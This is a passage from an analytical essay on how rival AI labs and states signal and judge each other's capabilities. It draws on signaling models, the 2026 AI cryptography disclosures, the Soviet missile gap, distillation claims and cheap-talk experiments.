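| B's belief that a lab that warns publicly is advanced | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Public warnings that provoke pursuit | 61% | 76% | 8% |
| Average effect of a public warning on the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.6 | +0.03 | −2.7 |

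The subsidy does not change B's belief about the sender, because B is indifferent only when that belief is 60 percent, and the number of advanced labs willing to issue warnings adjusts until B is indifferent again. A regulator who checked whether the warnings were still accurate, or still came from the same mix of labs, would find nothing wrong. But there would be 25 percent more warnings, and each would be 25 percent more likely to provoke pursuit, so warnings would provoke 56 percent more pursuit in total.

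The belief stays exactly constant because the model has only one kind of rival. Ding shows that if rivals differ in how much it costs them to speed up, the belief rises a little with the subsidy, and pursuit still increases. Once R reaches 6.6, B pursues after every warning, and the advanced labs' share of warnings can rise above 60 percent.

Rewards can also make warnings counterproductive. In the example, defenders who act on a warning lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while pursuit raises it by 4. A warning therefore helps on average only if it provokes pursuit less than 75 percent of the time. A subsidy that raises R to 5 pushes the frequency of pursuit just above that limit. The chance of an accident is lowest when R is about 2.5.

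Ding proves that when a lab's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt the lab itself, voluntary warnings reduce that risk. A lab that expected pursuit to do more harm than the defenders could prevent would stay silent. In the example, this motive is worth only 0.75 units, so most of a return of 4 must come from outside rewards, such as publicity. If Altman was right about Anthropic's motives, the company's willingness to issue the warning was not evidence that it expected the warning to make people safer, even though the flaws were real.

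A return as low as 0.75 has a drawback too, because it allows a second equilibrium in which no lab warns. Every lab stays silent because it expects B to treat any warning as a sure sign that the sender is advanced, and to pursue that lab. The intuitive criterion does not rule this equilibrium out, since both kinds of lab could gain from warning if B did not pursue them. A stricter test does rule it out. A less advanced lab would be willing to warn at higher risks of pursuit than an advanced lab would, so under this test B should attribute an unexpected warning to a less advanced lab.

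### What a confidential channel changes

Ding would remedy this by letting labs report to defenders without B finding out. Suppose a confidential report reaches fewer defenders and so returns 3.75 units to A instead of 4. An advanced lab loses 3 units from pursuit, so it prefers the confidential channel whenever the chance of pursuit exceeds 0.25/3, or about 8 percent.

That limits how often B can pursue. If B pursued more than 8 percent of the time, every advanced lab would report in confidence, only less advanced labs would warn publicly, and B would have nobody worth pursuing. So pursuit falls from 61 percent to 8 percent, and about a third of the advanced labs that report use the confidential channel. Total reports rise because labs have less to fear from reporting. B's belief about public warnings is still 60 percent, for the same reason as before. Reporting reduces the overall chance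 of an accident more than six times as much with the channel as without it.

The model is hard to test on the Mythos case. A week after Anthropic's warning, OpenAI expanded a program that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools. Ding notes that the program had been running since February and that one cannot tell from public records whether the warning affected OpenAI's schedule. Giving more defenders access is also different from speeding up research. Detecting pursuit would require comparing OpenAI's training runs with the plans it had made before April.

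### When rivals suspect that the evidence is inflated

Ding assumes that proof of a hazard cannot be disputed. But evidence about an AI model often consists of the lab's own tests, and a rival may suspect the lab of exaggerating the danger to slow everyone else down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, studies this problem. In its model, two labs each have a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

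One result is a trap in which both labs fear losing their position in the race, so they demand very strong evidence before they act, and even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. Another is that labs undermine trust in shared evidence when they choose what to disclose to make the danger look worse.

Selective reporting can make a failed safety test much weaker evidence of danger. Suppose B thinks there is a one in four chance that A's model is dangerous. A dangerous model always fails a safety test, and a harmless one fails by accident one time in ten. If B knows that A ran a single test and the model failed, B should raise its estimate to 77 percent. But if B assumes that A ran ten tests and reported only a failure, B should raise it to just 34 percent, because a harmless model would fail at least one of ten tests about 65 percent of the time.

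The ICML paper concludes that a warning is most credible to a rival that is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. The sender knows that a lab with a nearly equal model can soon run the same tests and would catch an exaggeration. A lab two years behind can't run those tests soon, so it has to take the sender's word.

Combined with Ding's model, this gives reason to doubt that warnings will slow a race. The rivals best able to confirm a danger are the ones close behind, who also have the most to gain from speeding up. Distant rivals are less of a threat but have more reason to suspect a trick.

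### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, two competing labs, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, each published a joint statement warning that their researchers had separately found "weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The labs withheld nearly all the evidence. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the government's *post-quantum* standards, newer forms of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

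The companies did not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected systems or explained whether the flaws broke those systems or only weakened the mathematical assumptions behind them. Without these details, a rival could not tell whether the companies had made a minor theoretical advance or a historic one.

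In July, Anthropic had been much more open about two other attacks. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Mythos Preview had found better ways to attack HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a reduced version of the common cipher AES. No system in use was at risk. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders could easily verify the HAWK attack by running the code against a weakened version of the scheme for a few hours and checking whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was harder to check. Anthropic could release proof of these claims because doing so endangered nobody. A lab that finds a weakness in a system people rely on has a good reason to withhold the proof, but a lab that has found very little and wants to seem powerful also has a reason to withhold it.

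Rivals could still learn something when two competitors make the same claim. Suppose B initially thinks there is a one in ten chance that today's best models can find such weaknesses. If the models can, both labs will find some and announce it. If they can't, each lab has a one in five chance of bluffing. B should raise its estimate to 36 percent after one announcement and, if the labs decide independently whether to bluff, to 74 percent after two. If the labs would only ever bluff together, the second announcement should not change B's estimate.

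Anthropic and OpenAI clearly coordinated the wording, and they did not say in their statement whether either had examined the other's results. Both wanted to look capable, and neither wanted the government to restrict its research. But each gave up the chance to present itself as the only lab with such a model, and it would have had little reason to do that if it doubted the other's claim. By keeping the dates secret, they also avoided revealing which of them had one first.

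The government's reaction was better evidence, because officials had heard from the labs directly. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and two other government offices confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. But the government already wanted that move because of the threat from quantum computers. An executive order in June had set deadlines for it, starting in 2030.

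Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relayed a New York Times story that the agency had asked both labs to pause cryptography research weeks earlier, before rumors about it spread online. A private request would be stronger evidence of progress than a public warning, because the NSA would not have made it to impress rivals. However, the story relied on anonymous sources, and Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*, reported on December 8 that the agency was disputing such accounts. The NSA would probably also dispute these accounts if it wanted foreign governments to think the findings were unimportant.

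*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gave rivals the most useful detail. It reported that the labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, a well-funded rival would know that the approach was promising and that the main obstacle was money. It also reported that Google had told the government of similar but lesser progress. Google did not sign the December 5 statement, so rivals should not assume that a lab that did not sign had found nothing.

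The companies' stated plans to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, instead of several years later, are also informative. A lab that had found nothing would have to do the same work for less protection. Outsiders can check part of this promise by connecting to a public server and seeing which encryption it offers, but they cannot see the internal systems. Both labs would also have had to make the change eventually. A rival that sees them meet the deadline can conclude that they took the weaknesses seriously, but cannot tell from this how good their models are.

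This episode also shows a limit of confidential reporting. In Ding's model, the confidential channel never leaks and defenders can act on a report without B noticing. According to VandeHei, the labs and the government kept their discussions secret for months. But the government can't persuade thousands of organizations to replace their encryption without telling them that something has changed. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which conflicting warnings left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. A lab can quietly report a flaw in one program to its maintainers, but if the flaw is in the mathematics that everyone uses, the defenders' response will alert rivals too.

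## What counts as costly for a state

When the NSA urged operators of sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, foreign governments could watch the United States spend money on a threat it had barely described. States have long tried to judge one another by such spending, and political scientists have worked out which kinds of cost make a state believable. They have mostly modeled how a state shows what it is willing to do, which is a separate question from whether the same costs can show what its AI program can do.

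### Four ways to pay

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders *sink costs* when they spend money up front, for example on mobilizing troops. They *tie hands* when they make backing down costly for themselves, usually by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning. In the equilibria of Fearon's games, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war because a leader who has publicly promised to fight finds it hard to retreat.

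Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these costs differ both in when the sender pays and in whether the payment depends on what the sender does later. These two distinctions allow two more kinds of cost. *Installment costs* fall due in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's soil, which Quek puts at about $260 million a year. *Reducible costs* come up front, but the sender can recoup them by keeping its word. A government that builds bomb shelters gets more value from them if it goes to war, so the shelters make its threat to fight more believable.

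CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gave AI examples of all four in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. The table's last column applies a different test, the separating condition from Spence's model, which is met if a signal is more costly or less beneficial for a state with a weak AI program than for a state with a strong one.

| Cost | When the sender pays | One of CSET's AI examples | Would it reveal a strong program? |
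|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | Building facilities to test AI systems | Hardly, since any rich state can build them |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models | Only if the promise is about performance |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Accounting for the use of AI chips in data centers | Partly, through what the accounts show |
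| Reducible | Now, but it can recoup some | Investing in models that people can interpret | A little, if a strong state has more use for them |

CSET did not design its examples to pass this test. Its *Summary of Decoding Intentions* presents costly signals as a way for policymakers to reveal their intent. A state's resolve can differ widely from its strength, since a weak state may care far more about a disputed border than a strong one does.

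Tying hands could still reveal capability if a government staked something on results. Suppose a minister promises that an AI system will run the country's largest port by June, and the government would lose 10 units if it broke the promise. If a strong program fails one time in five and a weak one nine times in ten, the expected loss from promising is 2 units with a strong program and 9 with a weak one. If being believed is worth 5 units, only a minister with a strong program would make the promise. A promise to regulate AI carefully would not distinguish strong programs from weak ones, because a government with a weak program can keep it just as easily.

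Quek tested how people react to the four costs by asking 1,707 American adults about a fictional country that threatens war over territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat.

| Cost | Average rating at 0 | At 2 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
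| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable than no cost only if it was reducible. Small costs of the other kinds had no such effect, perhaps because a half-hearted signal suggests half-hearted resolve. However, the ratings in the zero-cost column range from 3.11 to 4.45, although a cost of zero is the same whatever its name, so the wording alone moved them by more than a point. Comparisons along a row are therefore safer than comparisons between rows.

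### Promising not to use an advantage

A state that expects to lead in AI may want to reassure its rivals as well as impress them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider an adversary that fears the United States will use powerful AI to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get its way on everything indefinitely. The adversary might start a war to prevent this. To avoid that war, the United States would have to show it would not threaten other countries' survival even if it could.

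In their games, State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and State B does not. A sends a signal, then B decides whether to attack. If B holds back, A gains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose each side loses 4 units in a war, and that if A exploits the advantage, B loses 20, an aggressive A gains 10, and a restrained A gains nothing. Without a signal, B attacks if it thinks A is more than 20 percent likely to be aggressive, because a 20 percent chance of losing 20 is as bad as a certain loss of 4.

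Suppose A tries to reassure B by sinking costs. A restrained A would pay up to 4 units to avoid a war, but an aggressive A would pay up to 14 because it would also get to exploit its advantage. A costly signal works when the expense deters an aggressive state but not a restrained one. Here, any expense large enough to deter an aggressive A would also deter a restrained one, so B can learn nothing from it. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

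If A instead ties its hands, so that it would lose at least 10 units by exploiting its advantage, even an aggressive A has nothing to gain from doing so. Both types accept the penalty, and B stays at peace without learning which type it faces. A reducible cost has the same effect if A deposits 10 units and gets them back only by not exploiting its advantage.

| A's signal | Most a restrained A would pay to avoid war | Most an aggressive A would pay | Amount that makes exploitation pointless |
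|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk or installment cost | 4 | 14 | None |
| Penalty for exploiting (tied hands) | Any amount, since it never pays | Any amount, since it can refrain | 10 |
| Deposit returned for restraint (reducible) | Any amount, since it gets it back | Any amount, since it can refrain | 10 |

B can learn A's type in one case. An aggressive A might think it dangerous to leave its advantage unused, because B could later catch up. If that danger is worse than a war now, and the penalty for exploitation is at least 14, an aggressive A will refuse to tie its hands. B then learns that A is aggressive, but the result is a war.

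A penalty of 10 is hard to arrange in practice. One difficulty, which Patell and Guest call the *power shift problem*, is that the state will face the penalty after it has become much more powerful. Foreign governments could do little to punish it, voters might not object to a broken promise that benefited them, and a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to an economy that AI had transformed. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word, though an aggressive United States might be able to take them back by force.

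The other difficulty is the *type shift problem*. A restrained government may lose an election or change its mind as domination comes within reach. With the numbers above, B attacks under Patell and Guest's formula if it sees more than a 20 percent chance of such a change. The formula assumes that a newly aggressive government would exploit its advantage, but a penalty of 10 would also deter the new leaders unless they valued domination more than B had allowed for. The formula therefore applies to promises that were too weak to begin with.

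A state could also try to make exploitation impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. B would then have to verify that the known systems behave as described and that no secret ones exist. The second is especially hard to prove, and inspections could reveal how to build better models.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases in which B is unsure whether anyone can gain a decisive advantage, or whether A will. Suppose B thinks A is 40 percent likely to be aggressive and 30 percent likely to gain the advantage. B's expected loss from waiting is 0.4 × 0.3 × 20, or 2.4 units, which is less than what it would lose in a war. If a boast about American progress raised the 30 percent to 60, the expected loss would be 4.8, and B would attack. If diplomacy then halved B's estimate that A is aggressive, to 20 percent, the expected loss would return to 2.4.

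A state can reveal a capability by trying to reassure others about it. Patell and Guest propose stricter oversight of the secret programs in which the Pentagon might develop AI-derived weapons, but note that new rules could lead others to suspect that such weapons are on the way. A state's promise about how it will use a system is more alarming if nobody knew the state might have that system.

### What a rival can see for itself

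A state's statements and gestures may mislead, so its rivals also watch for things that are hard for it to fake. The political scientist Robert Jervis drew this distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Jervis's *signals* get their meaning from a shared understanding, and a liar can send them too. His *indices* are things that observers believe are inherently linked to a state's real capabilities or intentions. Spence used "indices" more narrowly, for traits that a job applicant cannot change.

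An index is reliable only while the sender cannot easily manipulate it. A state that knows what its rivals are counting can inflate the number they see. At a Moscow air show in 1955, Soviet commanders reportedly flew the same few bombers past Western observers more than once, and American estimates of the Soviet bomber fleet rose.

Large data centers seem to be good indices of AI progress. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and an empty shell could not pass as a working site for long because it would give off too little heat. Chips are harder to count, since smugglers can move them and companies can rent them abroad. Power use shows that a site is running, though not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

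The larger difficulty is that one training run may take very little of a big site's time. A site that draws one gigawatt could run about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, if each uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. At 40 percent of their rated speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days. An observer who measured the site's power use for a year could not tell whether its owner had completed ninety training runs of that size or none.

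Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. Kaplan also wrote in the December 4 statement that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. A commenter on backslashN's post noted that "most" means Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Even so, a rival would usually have overestimated Anthropic's training budget if it had inferred the budget from the models' abilities, and would have underestimated their abilities if it had worked from the budget.

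Readers have reason to discount the statement because it makes Anthropic look efficient and outsiders cannot check it. However, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic's cofounder Sam McCandlish acknowledged a competitive cost to disclosing the figures, which could encourage rivals who had thought they lacked the chips to compete. McCandlish also said that since June the company had recommended lowering the threshold for regulating large developers' models to 10²⁵ operations, a change it expected to affect Anthropic more than most developers. The recommendation fits Anthropic's claim to be efficient, but making it is much less costly than complying with the rule would be.

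Other evidence suggests that training compute has become a poorer guide. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when EU officials drafted the AI Act. Developers now get many of their gains from methods that a count of pretraining operations leaves out, such as training on synthetic data.

How long a lead in computing power lasts depends on how fast algorithms improve. An older estimate is that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall for models released from 2023 to 2025, including later stages of training. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power and access to the same algorithms would reach the leader's present level in about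 two years at the older rate, ten months at the 16-fold rate, and under seven months at the 60-fold rate.

Algorithms can't be photographed, and labs guard them closely. For example, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, saw internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's conclusions but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

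Data centers remain informative about research as a whole, because researchers have to test new algorithms on chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling compute alone would then speed up progress by about 37 percent. Tadepalli argues that accounting for the growth in Anthropic's research compute lowers the share of its acceleration due to AI from METR's figure of 80 percent to less than half. Kaplan, too, called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A rival can therefore treat a huge new site as evidence that its owner will be able to run many experiments, but should not treat a small one as proof of weakness.

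### The Soviet missile bluff

The United States once seriously misjudged a rival whose claims it could not check. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and announced that it could send rockets to any part of the world. On October 4 another R-7 put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Anyone with a radio could pick up its signal, so nobody could doubt that the Soviet Union had a very powerful rocket.

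Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made claims about missiles that outsiders could not easily check. In January 1959 he said that the Soviet Union had organized serial production of intercontinental missiles. In November he told journalists that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. Two months later he announced that he would cut the armed forces by a third, or 1.2 million men, because missiles had made so many soldiers unnecessary. The cut looked like a costly signal, since a state without missiles would be foolish to give up so many soldiers, but it also saved money, which Khrushchev wanted to do anyway.

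The R-7 was a poor weapon. It needed an enormous launch complex and many hours of preparation, and its crews could not keep it fueled for long because it ran on liquid oxygen. The Soviet Union built only about half a dozen launch pads for it while engineers worked on better missiles.

American intelligence officers knew of the tests but not of the decision to build so few. In late 1957 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 of these missiles within a few years. Air Force intelligence, whose service wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, later gave higher figures than the Army or Navy. Senators accused President Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

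Eisenhower had grounds for doubt. American U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found test sites but no large missile force, though they had covered only part of the country. Suppose the flights had photographed a fifth of the places where missiles might be. The chance of missing all of 20 randomly scattered bases would be about 1 percent, compared with 33 percent for five bases. The failure to find a large force was therefore evidence against one, even with partial coverage, unless the Soviet Union had put its bases where the planes had not flown. Eisenhower also could not answer critics in public without revealing the flights, which ended when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960.

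Satellite photographs settled the matter. In August 1960 the Air Force recovered the first film from Corona, a secret photographic satellite, and that one mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. In June 1961 American intelligence still estimated that the Soviet Union had between 50 and 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles, but as more film came in, the estimate fell to between 10 and 25 by September. In October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that the United States could do as much damage after absorbing a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first.

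Khrushchev's bluff gained him prestige for about four years, and perhaps made Washington more cautious. He tried to use his supposed strength to push the Western powers out of Berlin, but they stayed. The bluff also helped provoke an American missile buildup. Kennedy sped up the Polaris and Minuteman programs in early 1961, before estimates of Soviet missile strength fell sharply, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles. Some of that buildup would have happened anyway, since Eisenhower had started both programs and the armed services wanted them. But by 1962 the Soviet Union was far behind and everyone knew it. This was one reason Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba; another was that he wanted to protect Cuba from invasion. The crisis that followed brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

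AI announcements can also combine a real feat with an unverifiable claim about scale. Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had one good rocket, much as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof showed that its system could solve one very hard problem. Neither feat showed how often, or how cheaply, its maker could do such things. In both settings, listeners may also have their own reasons to believe that a rival is formidable, as when an air force wants bombers or a lab wants a bigger budget.

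Satellites can count missiles, but a trained AI model fits on a few storage drives, so no satellite could end a dispute about AI as Corona ended the missile gap. However, a rival can test an AI model once it is on sale, whereas the United States could not test an R-7. The missile bluff lasted four years, but the leading American AI labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a developer could benefit from a bluff that lasted only until its next release.

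### When the truth makes a race more dangerous

Washington was safer once it knew the truth about Soviet missiles. But in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that knowing a rival's capability can either lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on the conditions of the race.

An earlier and simpler model, from *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, helps to show why. Each of two teams has a capability, here equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and chooses a level of safety, also from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the higher capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its technology does not cause a disaster. In the most hostile version, a team values a rival's victory no more than a disaster.

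If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader can set its safety level equal to its lead. At any higher level, the other team could overtake it. If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is to set safety at half that capability, whatever its rival's capability is.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|
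| 0.9 and 0.8 | 55% | 90% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 55% | 20% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race safer when the leader is far ahead and learns that it can slow down, but more dangerous when the race is close and the leader learns that it cannot. These effects cancel out on average here, but not if capabilities can differ by more. If they range from 0 to 2, the average risk is 33 percent with secrecy and 42 percent with openness, because a lead beyond 1 adds no safety.

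By this reasoning, honest announcements from labs a few months apart in capability could increase the danger by showing each lab how close its rivals are. But the model leaves out an important benefit of openness because its teams cannot agree to slow down together. Rivals who wanted such an agreement would need to know enough about each other to check that both were keeping it.

### Distillation and the reading of Chinese progress

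American officials who test a Chinese model may also not know how much of its ability came from American models. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale. The agencies called the practice "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, and wrote that it greatly shortened their timelines and reduced their costs.

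If the distillation charge is true, a good score is weaker evidence of a lab's own ability. Suppose Washington thinks there is a one in four chance that a Chinese lab could keep up with the frontier on its own. A lab with that ability has an 80 percent chance of reaching a certain score, and a lab without it has a 10 percent chance if it doesn't use distillation. If the lab reaches the score, Washington should raise its estimate to 73 percent. But if distillation raises the weaker lab's chance to 60 percent, the estimate should rise to only 31 percent.

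A model is just as useful, or as dangerous, whether or not it was distilled from another, but distillation affects what an observer should expect next. A lab that mainly copies may stay close behind the leaders without being able to overtake them, and would slow down if it lost access to their models. Distillation also weakens the link between chips and ability, so an observer who counted only a Chinese lab's chips could underrate its current model.

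Each government has an interest in its own explanation of China's progress. If copying explains it, American officials have a stronger case for restricting access to models, and American companies can say that their lead is real. Chinese officials would rather credit their own engineers. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless but also defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. Neither that reply nor DeepSeek's earlier explanation that OpenAI's output had entered its training data by accident establishes how much the six companies relied on distillation.

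The advisory says that the companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests. Ten billion tokens would be less than a tenth of a percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek said it used to train V3. They could still matter, because a small set of worked solutions can improve a model's reasoning far more than the same amount of ordinary text. But the token count alone cannot show whether distillation was the main cause of Chinese progress. Reuters reported in November that one American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

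Copying also does not show that a rival cannot invent. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design that spies had obtained. Four years later, the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device of its own design. Better evidence of a Chinese lab's ability to invent would be a model that did something no American model could yet do, or steady progress after American companies had cut off its access. A slowdown would be harder to interpret if the United States tightened its limits on chips at the same time, since the lab might lack computing power rather than ideas.

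## How people and firms respond to claims: experiments and field evidence

To weigh a rival's claim by Bayes' rule, a lab or government needs to know how often a weaker developer would have made the same claim, and it usually has to guess. Experimenters avoid this problem because they set the truth and the sender's bias, so they can compare what people say and believe with the predictions of theoretical models. Studies of real companies involve higher stakes but give researchers less control, and most concern claims that rivals could eventually check.

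### Cheap talk in the laboratory

*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995) reported the first direct test of Crawford and Sobel's model. Each session randomly matched four senders with four receivers for twelve rounds. The sender saw which of four states was true and sent a free message that the receiver could not check. The receiver then chose one of four actions. When the two sides' interests were closer, senders revealed more and receivers matched the action to the state more often, as the model predicts.

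The test could not always distinguish trust from indifference. In this game, a receiver who ignores the message does equally well by choosing 2 or 3. If he happens to choose 2 after hearing "2" and 3 after hearing "3", he looks as if he believes the sender.

Cai and Wang (2003) ran a sharper test in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*. The three main sessions had 92 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer picked 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number to the sender, who reported a number to the receiver. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned the most by matching the true number, while senders earned the most if the action exceeded it by a bias that both players knew. Receivers learned the true number only after choosing, and no two people played together twice,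 so senders had no reputation to protect with their partners.

The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 means that two numbers have a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| Bias | True number and message (predicted, actual) | Message and action (predicted, actual) | True number and action (predicted, actual) |
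|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

Less information passed as the bias grew, which supports the model's central prediction. But at every bias above 0.5, senders revealed more, and receivers relied more on what they heard, than the equilibrium allows, a pattern economists call *overcommunication*. The receivers' difference at a bias of 1.2 could be due to chance.

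With a bias of 4, babbling is the only equilibrium, and a receiver should choose 5 whatever the sender says. Receivers would have earned an average of 71.6 points a round by doing so, but they earned only 65.8. Senders earned 36.9 points, more than the predicted 29.5.

The receivers lost points even though the messages were informative. When the message was 5, the true number was 1 in 44 percent of cases and 5 in only 29 percent. Many senders who saw a 1 apparently reported 5 because they wanted the receiver to choose 5, while others reported 5 because it was true. A receiver who believed this message would have earned about 70 points on average, while one who treated it as a 3 would have earned about 80. These senders inflated their claims much as the labs in Kartik's model do, although they faced no penalty for lying.

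### Why people say and believe too much

Cai and Wang explain the results by how many steps ahead people think. The simplest senders tell the truth, and the simplest receivers believe them. A slightly more sophisticated sender expects to be believed and adds the bias to the true number, as the language models did in the experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues. A receiver who expects this subtracts the bias, and a sender who expects that adds more. In theory, people continue this reasoning until messages mean nothing, but in practice most stop early. Cai and Wang could match about three-quarters of their participants to one of these types.

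Receivers were often paired with senders who were at a different step of reasoning. A receiver who subtracted 4 from an honest report of 7 chose 3 and lost almost as much as one who believed an exaggerated report. Practice did not clearly help, since behavior did not move toward the equilibrium in a session of 31 rounds.

People may also reveal too much because they dislike lying. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) compared the two explanations in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*. In their experiment, the sender saw a color, either blue or green. When it was blue, sender and receiver wanted the same action. When it was green, the sender wanted the receiver to think it was blue. The receiver could also choose a safe action that both could settle for. In equilibrium, the receiver should always choose this action, because a sender who saw green would copy any message that persuaded the receiver the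 color was blue.

Senders played in pairs and advised each other on what to say, which let the experimenters see their reasons. Most honest senders had chosen the message that would pay them the most if receivers acted as they expected. Those expectations often differed from what receivers would do in equilibrium. Honesty in a separate task, in which participants reported private information to the experimenters without affecting any other player, was a poor predictor of honesty in the game. Senders also behaved much the same whether or not they knew that a round would count toward the receiver's pay, so concern for the receiver cannot explain much of their behavior.

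The reason for honesty affects how far the results extend to AI labs. Executives who disliked lying might stay honest for years, but a lab that was honest because it misjudged its rivals could change its behavior after watching them ignore a few announcements.

Still, some overcommunication persists even among experienced players. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*, describe an experiment in which six senders and six receivers played forty rounds of a game with three types of sender. One type wanted to reveal itself, and another wanted to imitate it. Equilibrium theory implies that this imitation makes the first type's message useless. Yet in the last five rounds, the first type always got the response it wanted, because too few of the others copied it. Likewise, people might believe a strong lab's claim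 to be strong, as long as most weak labs haven't started making the same claim.

Credulity can also raise prices. In a market experiment from the same survey, sellers knew the quality of an asset and could describe it to buyers for free. Buyers often believed overoptimistic sellers and paid more than the assets were worth, although in theory they should have ignored the descriptions and no trade should have occurred. More trades took place than in a version without talk, mainly because of these high bids, not because sellers were honest. Credulity is not always harmful, since Blume and colleagues also describe bargaining experiments in which talk helped both sides make more profitable trades than any equilibrium allows.

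AI companies employ people to evaluate rivals' claims, and these evaluators should be harder to fool than students earning a few dollars in experiments. But unlike the students, who were told the truth after each round, the evaluators seldom get a report of whether a claim was true.

### Whether a cost makes a sender more believable

States often use costly signals, but the evidence for the theory behind them is weaker than that use might suggest. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, used an experiment because a real signal almost always comes with others, which makes it hard to tell which one an opponent is responding to. As the theory predicts, more determined senders were more likely to pay an extra cost. But receivers, who could see the payment but not the sender's determination, did not treat the payment as a sign of determination.

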